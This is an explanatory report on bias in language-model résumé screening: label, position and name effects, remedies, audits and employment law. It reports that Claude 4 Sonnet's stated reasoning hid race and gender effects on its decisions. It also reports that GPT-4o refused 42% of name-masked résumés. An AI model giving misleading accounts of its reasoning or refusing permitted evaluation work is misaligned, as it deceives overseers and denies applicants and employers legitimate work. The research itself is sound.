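### Scoring one résumé at a time

Pointwise scoring removes the effects of labels and order, but not those of names, layout and wording. It uses only 27% more input tokens than a single list, and far fewer than any form of averaging. However, software can accidentally reintroduce the effect of order, because coarse scores produce many ties and a sorting program may leave tied applicants in the order their files arrived.

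### Dividing out the model's usual preference

Du and Liu keep the whole list in one prompt and correct the label scores afterwards. They first run the model on a development set, a sample of past lists, and calculate the average score for each label. For a new list, they divide each label's score by its average:

corrected score(A) = observed score(A) / average score(A).

The invented example below has three candidates.

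| Label | Observed score | Average score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.17 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.25 |

The ranking reverses from A > B > C to C > B > A. Candidate A had the highest score, but that score was below the model's average for the letter A. The letters always run in alphabetical order, so "A" is always first, and dividing by the average corrects for both letter and position. If the software shuffles the letters, these averages no longer apply.

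The correction assumes that label and content act independently, so that the observed score is proportional to the model's preference for the label multiplied by its preference for the résumé. Du and Liu argue that this is reasonable because a letter carries no information about a résumé. But a letter also marks the résumé's position, and the position a model favours can depend on the candidates' quality. Llama 3 8B chose the first of two résumés 82% of the time in the best tier and never in the weakest, with an average of 43% across four tiers. Treating these shares as scores and dividing each position's share by its average would worsen the bias in the best tier, raising the first candidate's share from 82% to 86%.

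Good candidates also have to be spread evenly over the labels in the development set. Suppose a model has no preference for any letter, but the development lists are in retrieval order, so the best candidate usually has "A". The averages could again be 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, this time because the candidates differ in merit. The correction would then penalise future candidates for being labelled "A".

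Du and Liu ordered their lists alphabetically by name, so a candidate's letter had no systematic link with merit, but the approved résumés could still be spread unevenly across the letters by chance. They estimated the averages from 100 records. With fifteen letters, each would have the approved résumé about seven times on average, but one could easily have it four times and another nine. An accurate model would then give the letter with nine a much higher average for that reason alone. Rotating each of the 100 lists through all fifteen places would fix this and take a one-off 1,500 calls.

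The method needs token probabilities, which limits it mostly to open models. It also needs new averages whenever the prompt, the model or the number of candidates changes.

### Putting the likely matches first

Du and Liu tested a second method that needs little computation, a pre-ranker. It averages the word embeddings in the posting and in each résumé, calculates the cosine similarity between the posting's average and each résumé's, and puts the most similar résumés first. The table shows how often each model ranked the approved résumé first with each method.

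| Model | Neither | Pre-ranker | Correction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 7.9% | 22.8% | 8.6% | 25.2% |
| Small model, trained on lists | 70.5% | 75.3% | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Small model, redesigned and trained | 79.5% | 79.7% | 80.3% | 81.0% |
| Large commercial model | 68.2% | 70.0% | – | – |

The correction helped the trained model most. It added less than one point for the untrained model, whose bias was severe, even though Du and Liu conclude that models with stronger bias benefit more. The untrained model did little better than chance before the correction, so it probably had little ability for the correction to recover.

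The pre-ranker uses the model's position bias instead of removing it. It puts the résumés that the embeddings prefer in the positions that the language model favours, which makes the model more likely to choose them. The untrained model's jump from 7.9% to 22.8% may therefore be due more to the embeddings than to the model. An applicant whose résumé lost its line breaks in conversion could drop in the pre-ranking and then be further disadvantaged by the worse position. If a model favours later positions, as those tested by Roy and colleagues did, the pre-ranker would put the best matches at a disadvantage.

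Pre-ranking also conflicts with the correction because it puts good candidates under "A", so averages taken from pre-ranked lists would mix merit with bias. If similarity to the posting is useful, an employer can add it to the final score with a chosen weight and still shuffle the list.

### Training a model to ignore labels and places

Du and Liu built L3TR, the redesigned model in the table, by making three changes to a small open model and training it on recruiters' past approvals. Training adjusted only a small set of added parameters and rewarded the model for giving a high score to the approved résumé in each list.

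The first change was to draw the labels for each training list at random from a larger set, so that training covers every label and favours none. Each list had only four résumés because longer lists need too much memory during training, so ordinary labels would have limited training to "A" to "D".

The second change, block attention, stops ordinary tokens in Dunn's résumé from drawing on Lindqvist's. Only ten special tokens at the start of each résumé, one of them added for this purpose, can draw on the rest of the prompt. These tokens are meant to summarise their own résumé and compare it with the others.

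The third change, local position encoding, numbers the tokens of each résumé as if that résumé came directly after the job posting, so all fifteen start at the same distance from it. With ordinary numbering and résumés of average length, the fifteenth would start about 17,000 tokens after the posting ends, and common encodings weaken attention over such distances.

Du and Liu then removed one change at a time. The table shows how often the right candidate or job was ranked first when they left out either the pre-ranker or the probability correction. The second task, recommending jobs to applicants, used a larger model.

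| Version | Recommending applicants | Recommending jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three changes | 70.5% | 83.0% |
| All except block attention | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| All except random labels | 77.2% | 85.8% |
| All except local position encoding | 76.4% | 86.7% |
| All three | 79.5% | 86.8% |

Without block attention, the other two changes did more harm than good, probably because local position encoding gives tokens in different résumés the same position numbers, and a model that can still read across all the résumés may mix them up. Local position encoding had little effect on job recommendation, where the listed texts are about a third as long. This fits the idea that the encoding helps by reducing distance.

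The three changes together removed most of the plain model's position bias. But we can't tell which change was responsible, because Du and Liu measured that bias only for the plain model and the full version, and the table reports accuracy instead.

Training also requires a lot of data, in this case 30,810 approved matches for 1,198 jobs, and block attention requires changes to the model's code. A simpler alternative is to train the same small model to judge one résumé at a time. Trained this way, it ranked the approved résumé first in 70.5% of lists, the same as the plain listwise version, and had a higher mean reciprocal rank (0.813 against 0.768).

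A model trained on recruiters' choices can learn their prejudices too. None of the three changes prevents this, and Du and Liu leave fairness between groups to future work.

### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest remedy for name effects is an instruction in the prompt. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, five models scored 60 Japanese-format résumés from 1 to 10, with each résumé shown under twelve women's and twelve men's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on average. When the prompt told the models to disregard the name and gender completely, the gap was 0.137 points, a reduction that chance could explain. The 95% interval allows for a reduction of up to 0.068 points, about two-fifths of the original gap, so the instruction may have helped a little. The researchers tried only one wording of it.

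*Small Changes, Big Impact* tested two fairness-related instructions, but not a general instruction to be fair. With "Identical candidates should receive identical scores" added to the prompt, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups was 6.1 points, compared with 6.7 under the original prompt. Asking models to explain their decisions raised the average gap slightly, though the direction of the change varied across the 18 models.

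Instructions against bias can look much more effective in a simple test than in use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With a plain prompt, gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta's page, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, although the instructions were still in the prompt. Across all models and settings, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates and women.

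Details of the prompt interacted unpredictably. Three commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, then came back when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description made little difference, though those phrases might explain the direction of the bias.

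The models' explanations didn't reveal the problem either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either one. A recruiter reading the explanations would see only plausible comments about skills.

### Masking names and other cues

Masking names prevents a model from responding to them. It is easy to do, because a filter can replace names before the text reaches the model, but the filter also has to run before the embedding stage. Removing one cue while leaving another is less effective. When Rozado had models choose people for promotions, mortgages and other favourable outcomes, they chose the woman 56.4% of the time if the prompt gave both a name and a stated gender. Without the gender field, they still chose her 54.1% of the time, probably because the names remained.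 However, a very small disadvantage for white candidates disappeared when he removed the ethnicity field, even though the names stayed.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gender gap. The test's design guaranteed this result, because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name. Without it they were identical, so any remaining gap had to be random variation. The test confirms that the names caused the gap, but real résumés contain other signs of gender, so removing names from them may be less effective.

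The filter replaced each name with a placeholder marking a private person, which led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the masked résumés. An employer should count refusals after masking and try another placeholder if necessary, but replacing names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" brings back the preference for one letter over the other.

The remaining cues are harder to remove. Languages and hobbies can still reveal ethnicity and gender, and colleges can suggest race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni group to anonymised résumés and found that models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Masking every cue would also remove languages and degrees that some jobs require. An employer can use the relevance questions in the previous section to decide which details to hide.

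Masking can also hide a gap in outcomes between groups from the employer. Rozado recommends continuing to track outcomes by group, since other cues may still produce one. The employer then has to store the group data where the model can't read them.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks propose changing how the model represents race and gender while it processes a prompt. At each layer, a model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its activations. The researchers ran prompts that signalled different races and averaged the activations for each group. They scaled the difference between the two averages to get a direction, u, that represents race inside the model. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

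For each direction, they calculate the midpoint b between the two groups and move every token's activations v to it:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

The product v · u measures how far the activations lie along the direction. Suppose prompts with white names average 4 on this measure and prompts with Black names average −2. The midpoint is 1, so the edit sets every token's value to 1, whichever name the résumé has, and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged.

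In four open models, the edit reduced gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting and usually below 1. It also worked when a college was the only sign of a candidate's race. This is good evidence that the directions capture more than particular names, because the researchers had derived them from a separate set of invented decisions. The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, the collection of exam questions used to test general ability, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

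The method requires access to the model's weights. The tests compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women, mostly without detailed job descriptions. The edit targets what names in a group have in common, so it may not remove a preference between two names from the same group. Karvonen and Marks cite a related attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025), which roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models but transferred poorly to other prompts.

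*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) suggests why a fair result under one prompt may not last. The researchers gave open models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. The decisions showed no racial gap, but in the main model, Gemma 3 12B, the difference between the internal representations of the two groups grew from layer to layer. When the researchers added this difference back at a sensitive middle layer, nearly all the targeted decisions reversed. The effect was much stronger in one direction than in the other, and the stronger direction differed between Gemma and Qwen2.5.

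Tripathy and Buckmann added the difference at five to forty times its normal size, so the reversals show how the information can affect decisions under extreme conditions rather than in ordinary use. Another of their tests raises a more practical concern. A second language model rewrote the prompt, without explicitly asking for bias, until the decisions were biased against applicants with Black-associated names. Tripathy and Buckmann didn't test the edit proposed by Karvonen and Marks, so it is not known whether that edit would prevent such reversals.

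### Checks to repeat after every change

A result for one model is weak evidence about its successor. Gao and colleagues, for example, found that racial preferences changed after GPT-3.5. An employer therefore needs a fixed set of test résumés, covering several jobs and levels of quality, to rerun whenever the model, prompt or file conversion changes. The tests should use the full prompt from the live system, including any company description.

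1. *Set the limits.* Before seeing any results, write down how many changed decisions, and how large a gap between groups, would stop the new version from going live.
2. *Repeat unchanged inputs.* This measures random variation, which every later check has to exceed. Count refusals and unreadable answers too.
3. *Change the qualifications.* Remove a required skill from some résumés and add a preferred one to others. If the scores don't respond, a lack of bias in the later checks means nothing.
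4. *Swap labels and order separately.* Use all four presentations of each pair, and report strong and weak candidates separately so that opposite preferences can't cancel out.
5. *Swap names within and between groups.* Count both how many decisions change and whom the changes favour. If the system masks names, run this check on the original files to see whether the filter catches them all.
6. *Damage the layout.* Remove line breaks from one résumé at a time and then from the whole pool, and see who drops out at the retrieval stage.
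7. *Recalculate and retest the remedies.* Estimate new averages for a probability correction and new directions for an internal edit. Then repeat steps 2 to 6 with the remedies switched on, since removing a strong order effect can expose a name effect that it had hidden.

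## Fairness and employment law

An employer that screens applicants with a language model can be unfair to groups, for example by inviting fewer women than equally qualified men to interview. It can also be unfair to individuals by choosing between them arbitrarily, for example by rejecting an applicant because his résumé was labeled "B". Employment law and the audits it requires deal almost entirely with unfairness to groups. Label and position bias mostly cause arbitrary decisions, which these audits can miss completely.

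### A perfect impact ratio

The impact ratio compares how often a system selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, combine the rule with a test of statistical significance. With selection rates s₁ and s₂, group sizes n₁ and n₂, and a selection rate p for both groups together, they calculate

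z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

and require a value of at least 1.96.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and a system picks 30 of each. Both selection rates are 30%, so the impact ratio is 1.0. The employer then shuffles the letters used to label the résumés, changes nothing else and reruns the system. It again picks 30 men and 30 women, but only 36 of these 60 people were in the first selection. If repeating the original run with unchanged labels returns the same 60 people, the relabeling caused the other 24 selections to change. A lottery would pick about 18 of the same people twice, so 36 is less than halfway between chance and full consistency. A group audit would pass both runs because it compares only the selection rates for men and women.

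In a pool this small, the audit could also miss a real group difference. If the system picked 30 men and 23 women, the ratio would be 0.77, but the difference would not be statistically significant (z = 1.1). It would become significant only if the number of women picked fell to 18, for a ratio of 0.6.

The ratio also depends on where the employer sets the cut-off. When Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate real applicants for teaching jobs from 1 to 5, Black and Hispanic applicants had higher selection rates than white applicants at a cut-off of 5, lower rates at a cut-off of 4, and nearly equal rates at a cut-off of 3. The differences at the highest cut-off were too imprecise to show which group the model favoured.

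A label preference affects the impact ratio when one group always has the favoured label. The models Rozado tested chose "Candidate A" 52.3% of the time. If every man were "A" and every woman "B", the women's impact ratio would be 47.7 / 52.3 = 0.91, which passes the four-fifths test. If every man came first, the 63.5% preference for first place would give women a ratio of 0.57, which fails. These figures apply to forced choices between two people. The same preference could produce quite different ratios in a system that selects one applicant in fifty.

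### From surname initials to group differences

Alphabetical order could unintentionally favour some groups, though less strongly than giving every man the letter "A" would. If software sorts applicants by surname and letters them in order, the surname's initial largely determines both the label and the position. Groups whose surnames tend to fall in different parts of the alphabet would then have different chances. For example, many Sikh women have the surname Kaur and many Sikh men have the surname Singh, so an alphabetical list would tend to put these women ahead of these men.

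This is an inference from the separate findings on labels and order, and the size of any effect depends on how surnames are distributed in a given pool. The link between ethnicity and alphabetical position may often be weak. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) used the surnames Chen, Kim, Nguyen and Tran for Asian candidates and Hernandez, Lopez, Martinez and Rodriguez for Hispanic ones. Both sets are spread across the alphabet, though four names per group, chosen by researchers, are weak evidence about a whole population.

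Suppose the first half of an alphabetical list has a 36% chance of selection and the second half 24%. If 60% of one group and 40% of another have surnames in the first half, their selection rates are

0.6 × 36% + 0.4 × 24% = 31.2%

0.4 × 36% + 0.6 × 24% = 28.8%.

The impact ratio is 0.92, so even a strong order effect passes the four-fifths rule. The ratio would fall below 0.8 only if about 78% of one group and 22% of the other had surnames in the first half. The gap at 0.92 would also be hard to detect, because a test with 80% power would need about 5,700 applicants in each group.

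An employer can test what causes a gap between groups by running the same pool of candidates through the model from A to Z and again from Z to A. If the gap reverses when the list is reversed, the order or the letters caused it.

### When many employers use the same system

The 24 people in the first example may not have a moral complaint. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that one employer's arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. After considering broader meanings of "arbitrary", such as unpredictable or bound by no rule, they define a selection method as arbitrary if the evidence suggests that it serves the employer's own aims worse than another method the employer could use. A preference for "Candidate A" fits this definition, because the employer gains nothing from it and sometimes loses the better applicant.

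Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary hiring method would wrong applicants only if employers owed them a duty to pursue the employers' own interests efficiently, and they see no basis for that duty. They allow a possible exception when an employer has announced its criteria and applicants have relied on them. This could cover many job postings, since someone who spends time applying for a job that asks for SQL expects to be judged on SQL rather than alphabetical order. On their account, the employer would then wrong applicants by breaking a promise, not by choosing arbitrarily.

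They also answer the objection that like cases deserve like treatment. They argue first that an algorithm gives the same result for the same input. This argument is weaker for language models, since some commercial systems have scored identical CVs differently. Their second argument still applies to language models. They say that a rule that separates two equally good applicants is a poor rule for the employer's purpose, which returns us to the question of whether the employer owes anyone a better one.

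Creel and Hellman's judgment changes when many employers use the same system, or different systems trained on similar data. A person whom one system wrongly rejects may then lose access to much of the job market. They argue that exclusion on that scale affects a person's life seriously enough to need a justification, which an arbitrary method can't provide. They recommend spreading the errors across different applicants. Several models may be about equally accurate overall but reject different good applicants, so an employer could pick one at random for each decision.

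By this argument, it matters whether the disadvantage from a surface feature follows the applicant from one employer to the next. If employers shuffle their letters, Dunn is unlikely to be unlucky everywhere, but alphabetical lists put him in a similar place each time. A preference between names is worse in this respect, because an applicant has the same name at every employer and shuffling can't change it.

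#### Objections

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that a shared system excludes more people. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will not get one whether or not the employers share a ranking. A candidate rejected by one employer can still be hired by another, because when employers hire in turn from the same ranking, the runner-up at the first firm is the top candidate at the second. They also doubt that passing a screening stage is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job.

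They then consider whether a shared ranking is unfair because it gives some people no chance at all, while varied systems give nearly everyone some chance. They reply that candidates differ in merit, so equal chances aren't the ideal. If the fair chances for two candidates were 90% and 10%, a system that gave them 100% and 0% would come closer than one that gave them 50% each. They also point out that a decent system responds to new qualifications and recent performance, so the same people wouldn't necessarily lose year after year. A single system also makes discrimination easier to find and correct, because one ranking explains all the outcomes.

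The point about the number of jobs also applies to surface features. A shared preference for surnames early in the alphabet changes who is unemployed, but not how many people are. The other replies are weaker here because merit can't justify chances that depend on alphabetical position, and candidates can't improve that position by gaining experience. Hedden and Raghavan accept a different argument for variety: several independent systems together contain more information about candidates than any single system of equal quality. Combining the systems into one could keep this advantage, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical.

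### Disparities that pooling hides

Bommasani and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence on a shared system in real use. They obtained data from pymetrics, a vendor that screened 3.4 million applicants for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics used game-based assessments, not language models. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and a machine-learning model compared their play with that of the employer's current staff. The study does not measure label, position or name effects, but its findings on how to count disparities apply to any screening system.

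Across all positions, the system recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is therefore 0.90, and the vendor passes. The researchers then calculated the ratio separately for each position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. After correction for multiple tests, the system had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. Grouping the positions by occupation hid nearly all of the disparities.

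Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, illustrates the effect with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The tool looks fair when its recommendations are averaged across jobs, but a Black applicant for a finance job is at a serious disadvantage. The summary gives the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications. A higher share of Black applicants, 30.7%, applied to at least one affected position.

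#### Rejection everywhere

The study also tested Creel and Hellman's worry about repeated exclusion. Of the applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation for any of them. The system turned down 41.8% of applications on average, so if ten decisions at that rate were independent, about one applicant in 6,000 would be turned down for all ten. This comparison is rough, because people who apply to ten positions may choose more selective ones, but the study's own baseline, which uses the actual rates, is also lower than the observed share.

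This is partly because the vendor stored each applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one bad session could affect many applications. Applicants who send the same résumé to several employers that use the same language model face a similar risk.

It is harder to tell how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues compare their data with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, one company's rejections looked independent of another's. But Kline and colleagues had designed the applications to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and even unrelated systems would often reject a weak applicant. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell how much of the excess came from these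 differences.

Their simulation ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52. But nobody applies everywhere, and when the researchers limited applicants to models plausibly within their reach, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%. If the models' decisions were independent, it would have taken ten.

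### Human recruiters

People also discriminate by name. In a 2004 field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, which Wilson and colleagues summarise, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, an impact ratio of 0.67. The title of a 2017 meta-analysis by Quillian and colleagues, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, reports no change in racial discrimination in hiring over time. Discrimination isn't spread evenly across jobs, however. Kline and colleagues detected it against Black-sounding names in about 7% of the jobs they tested.

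Name effects in recent language models are smaller than those in the human experiments and often go in the opposite direction. In experiments by Wang, Shen and Thaler, models selected Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white candidates, an impact ratio of 0.93 for white candidates. The comparison is loose because the human experiments measured callbacks from real employers, while the model experiments measured choices in a laboratory.

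Human choices can be arbitrary too. *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High Stakes Decisions* compared recruiting decisions by people and AI systems and found that a mixture with a large share of random selection described the human decisions better. On Creel and Hellman's view, this randomness has an advantage because a recruiter's whim affects only the applicants for one job, and the next recruiter has different whims.

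### Human reviewers

A human reviewer could in principle catch a model's bias before it affects anyone. Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people recruited online, who completed 1,526 usable screening tasks for 16 occupations. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and their names and memberships signalled their race. The fifth was unqualified. Participants had to pick an uneven number from the two groups, so the researchers could see which group they favoured.

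The AI recommendations were simulated, which let the researchers set the bias exactly. The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates of how often participants picked more white candidates.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

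Participants followed moderately biased recommendations just as closely. Doubting the system only partly reduced its influence. For high-status jobs, people who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates when the system recommended only the other candidates. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to shift some choices by up to 13 percentage points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

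The participants weren't professional recruiters. The four qualified candidates were equally good by design, and the system never recommended the unqualified one, so following its recommendation never meant choosing a weaker candidate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reviewers would accept a clearly worse applicant. But reviewers corrected very little of the system's bias in close decisions, where label and position bias have the most influence. A bias toward a particular letter label would probably be even harder to notice than the racial pattern in this test, because the people it favours have nothing visible in common.

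In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), some models reduced the bias of joint human-AI decisions and others increased it. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, which describes the experiment with simulated recommendations, concludes that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough. Reviewers would be more likely to catch a surface effect if they saw the candidates in a new order and made a first choice before seeing the model's ranking.

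### What the rules would detect

Private employers in the United States have no general legal duty to avoid arbitrary hiring decisions. The rules below therefore apply to label and position bias only indirectly, except perhaps those of the European Union.

| Rule | Main requirement | Would it reveal label or position bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (United States) | No unjustified disadvantage by race, sex, religion or national origin | Only through a group difference |
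| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Yearly independent audit of impact ratios by race and sex | Only through a group difference in the audited data |
| California's 2025 regulations | No discrimination through automated systems; four years of records | Only through a group difference, though records could help trace the cause |
| Illinois's amended Human Rights Act | No discriminatory effect from AI in hiring; notice to applicants | Only through a group difference |
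| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination; impact assessments | Only through a group difference |
| EU AI Act | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and human oversight | Possibly, as a test of accuracy or robustness |

#### Federal law in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both deliberate unequal treatment and disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. A low impact ratio can start an investigation, but it doesn't prove a violation. The employer can defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. A claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally useful alternative that discriminates less.

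An employer whose alphabetical list disadvantaged a group would struggle to make either defence. Creel and Hellman point out that an arbitrary criterion can't meet the test of business necessity, and a letter assigned by software has no connection with the job. Shuffling the list is also an obvious alternative that takes almost no effort. The applicant would have difficulty proving the group difference in the first place, since the ratio in the surname example was 0.92.

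Name effects are closer to ordinary discrimination, whichever group they favour. Title VII also protects men and white applicants, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court held that claimants from majority groups face no higher burden of proof. A model that favours women's or Black-sounding names therefore also creates a legal risk.

Federal guidelines from 1978 apply the impact ratio job by job. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, draws the same lesson from the pymetrics study and tells its members that they remain accountable for decisions made with AI. Federal enforcement is less certain because Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order didn't repeal the statute, and applicants can still sue.

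The EEOC's first settlement over automated hiring involved a much simpler system than a language model. According to The AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV — and It Has a Bias Problem* (2026), iTutorGroup paid $365,000 after its software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Anyone who read that rule could see whom it excluded, but detecting a language model's preference for candidates labeled with a particular letter requires testing.

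#### New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers to get an independent bias audit and notify applicants before using an automated hiring tool. The auditor compares the rates at which the tool selects people from different groups or, if the tool gives scores, the share of each group that scores above the median. Gaebler and colleagues note that the law doesn't require employers to do anything if one group's rate is low compared with another's. Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Researchers found only nineteen published audits from the first six months.

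A system with serious disparities or strong label bias could pass the audit. The city's guidance lets a vendor combine data from several employers, and its example appears to merge all the positions. This kind of pooling hid the disparities in the pymetrics data. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate the ratio for each position.

The median calculation also has weaknesses, as a comparison by the recruitment-software company Eightfold shows. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) scored about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs with nine language models and the company's own model. The lowest racial impact ratio was 0.957 for Eightfold's model and between 0.640 and 0.809 for the language models. But each model's figure is for the group it treated worst, which can be small. GPT-4o's 0.774 was for Native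 American candidates, with a margin of error of 0.071, while its ratio for Black candidates was 0.860.

The résumés had no names, and the prompt included an instruction not to judge candidates by race. The gaps must therefore come from other parts of the résumés, which could include real differences in experience as well as cues to ethnicity. An impact ratio can't distinguish between these explanations, and a name-swapping test would have found nothing here. The researchers work for the company whose model did best, so an independent test would be more persuasive.

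#### California, Illinois and Colorado

California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing employment discrimination law to automated systems. A court may consider whether an employer tested for bias and what it did about the results, which gives employers a reason to test even though the regulations do not require a particular method. Employers must keep records for four years, which could help an applicant show that the order of candidates affected a decision, if the records include the prompts.

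An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, bans employers from using AI in hiring if it has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. It also bans using ZIP codes as a stand-in for a protected group. The amendment doesn't name surname initials, but the ban on discriminatory effects could cover them if their use disadvantaged a protected group.

As passed in 2024, Colorado's law requires developers and employers to take reasonable care to guard against discrimination by high-risk systems, including those used in hiring. Lawmakers later postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, and continued to debate changes after that, so employers need to check the current version before relying on these duties.

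#### The European Union

The EU AI Act classifies systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Bommasani and colleagues write that the duties for such systems begin on August 2, 2026. The AI Downside, a blog, reported later in August that the EU had postponed them to December 2, 2027, the latest date the European Commission had proposed for these systems in November 2025.

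Once they apply, these duties could cover arbitrary decisions even when outcomes don't differ by group. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and a system that changes 24 of 60 selections when the candidates' letter labels change is hard to call robust. Whether a provider must test for this will depend on technical standards and how regulators read them. The Act also requires that human overseers be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. That awareness may not be enough, because people closely followed even recommendations they considered poor.

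### *Mobley v. Workday*

Most of these rules put the main responsibility on the employer, but the employer often can't see the prompt, the labels or the order in which a vendor's software presents applicants. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, concerns whether the vendor is liable too. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its software. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability.

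In July 2024 the court allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 it gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

The agency theory matters for surface effects because a vendor can test for them across employers, which no single employer can do. It can run the same applicants through the system with different letters and in different orders, then compare the results. If courts hold vendors liable, the test records could become evidence. A claimant would still have to connect the effect to race, age or another protected characteristic, so someone who lost an interview only because they were labeled "B" would have no claim under these theories.
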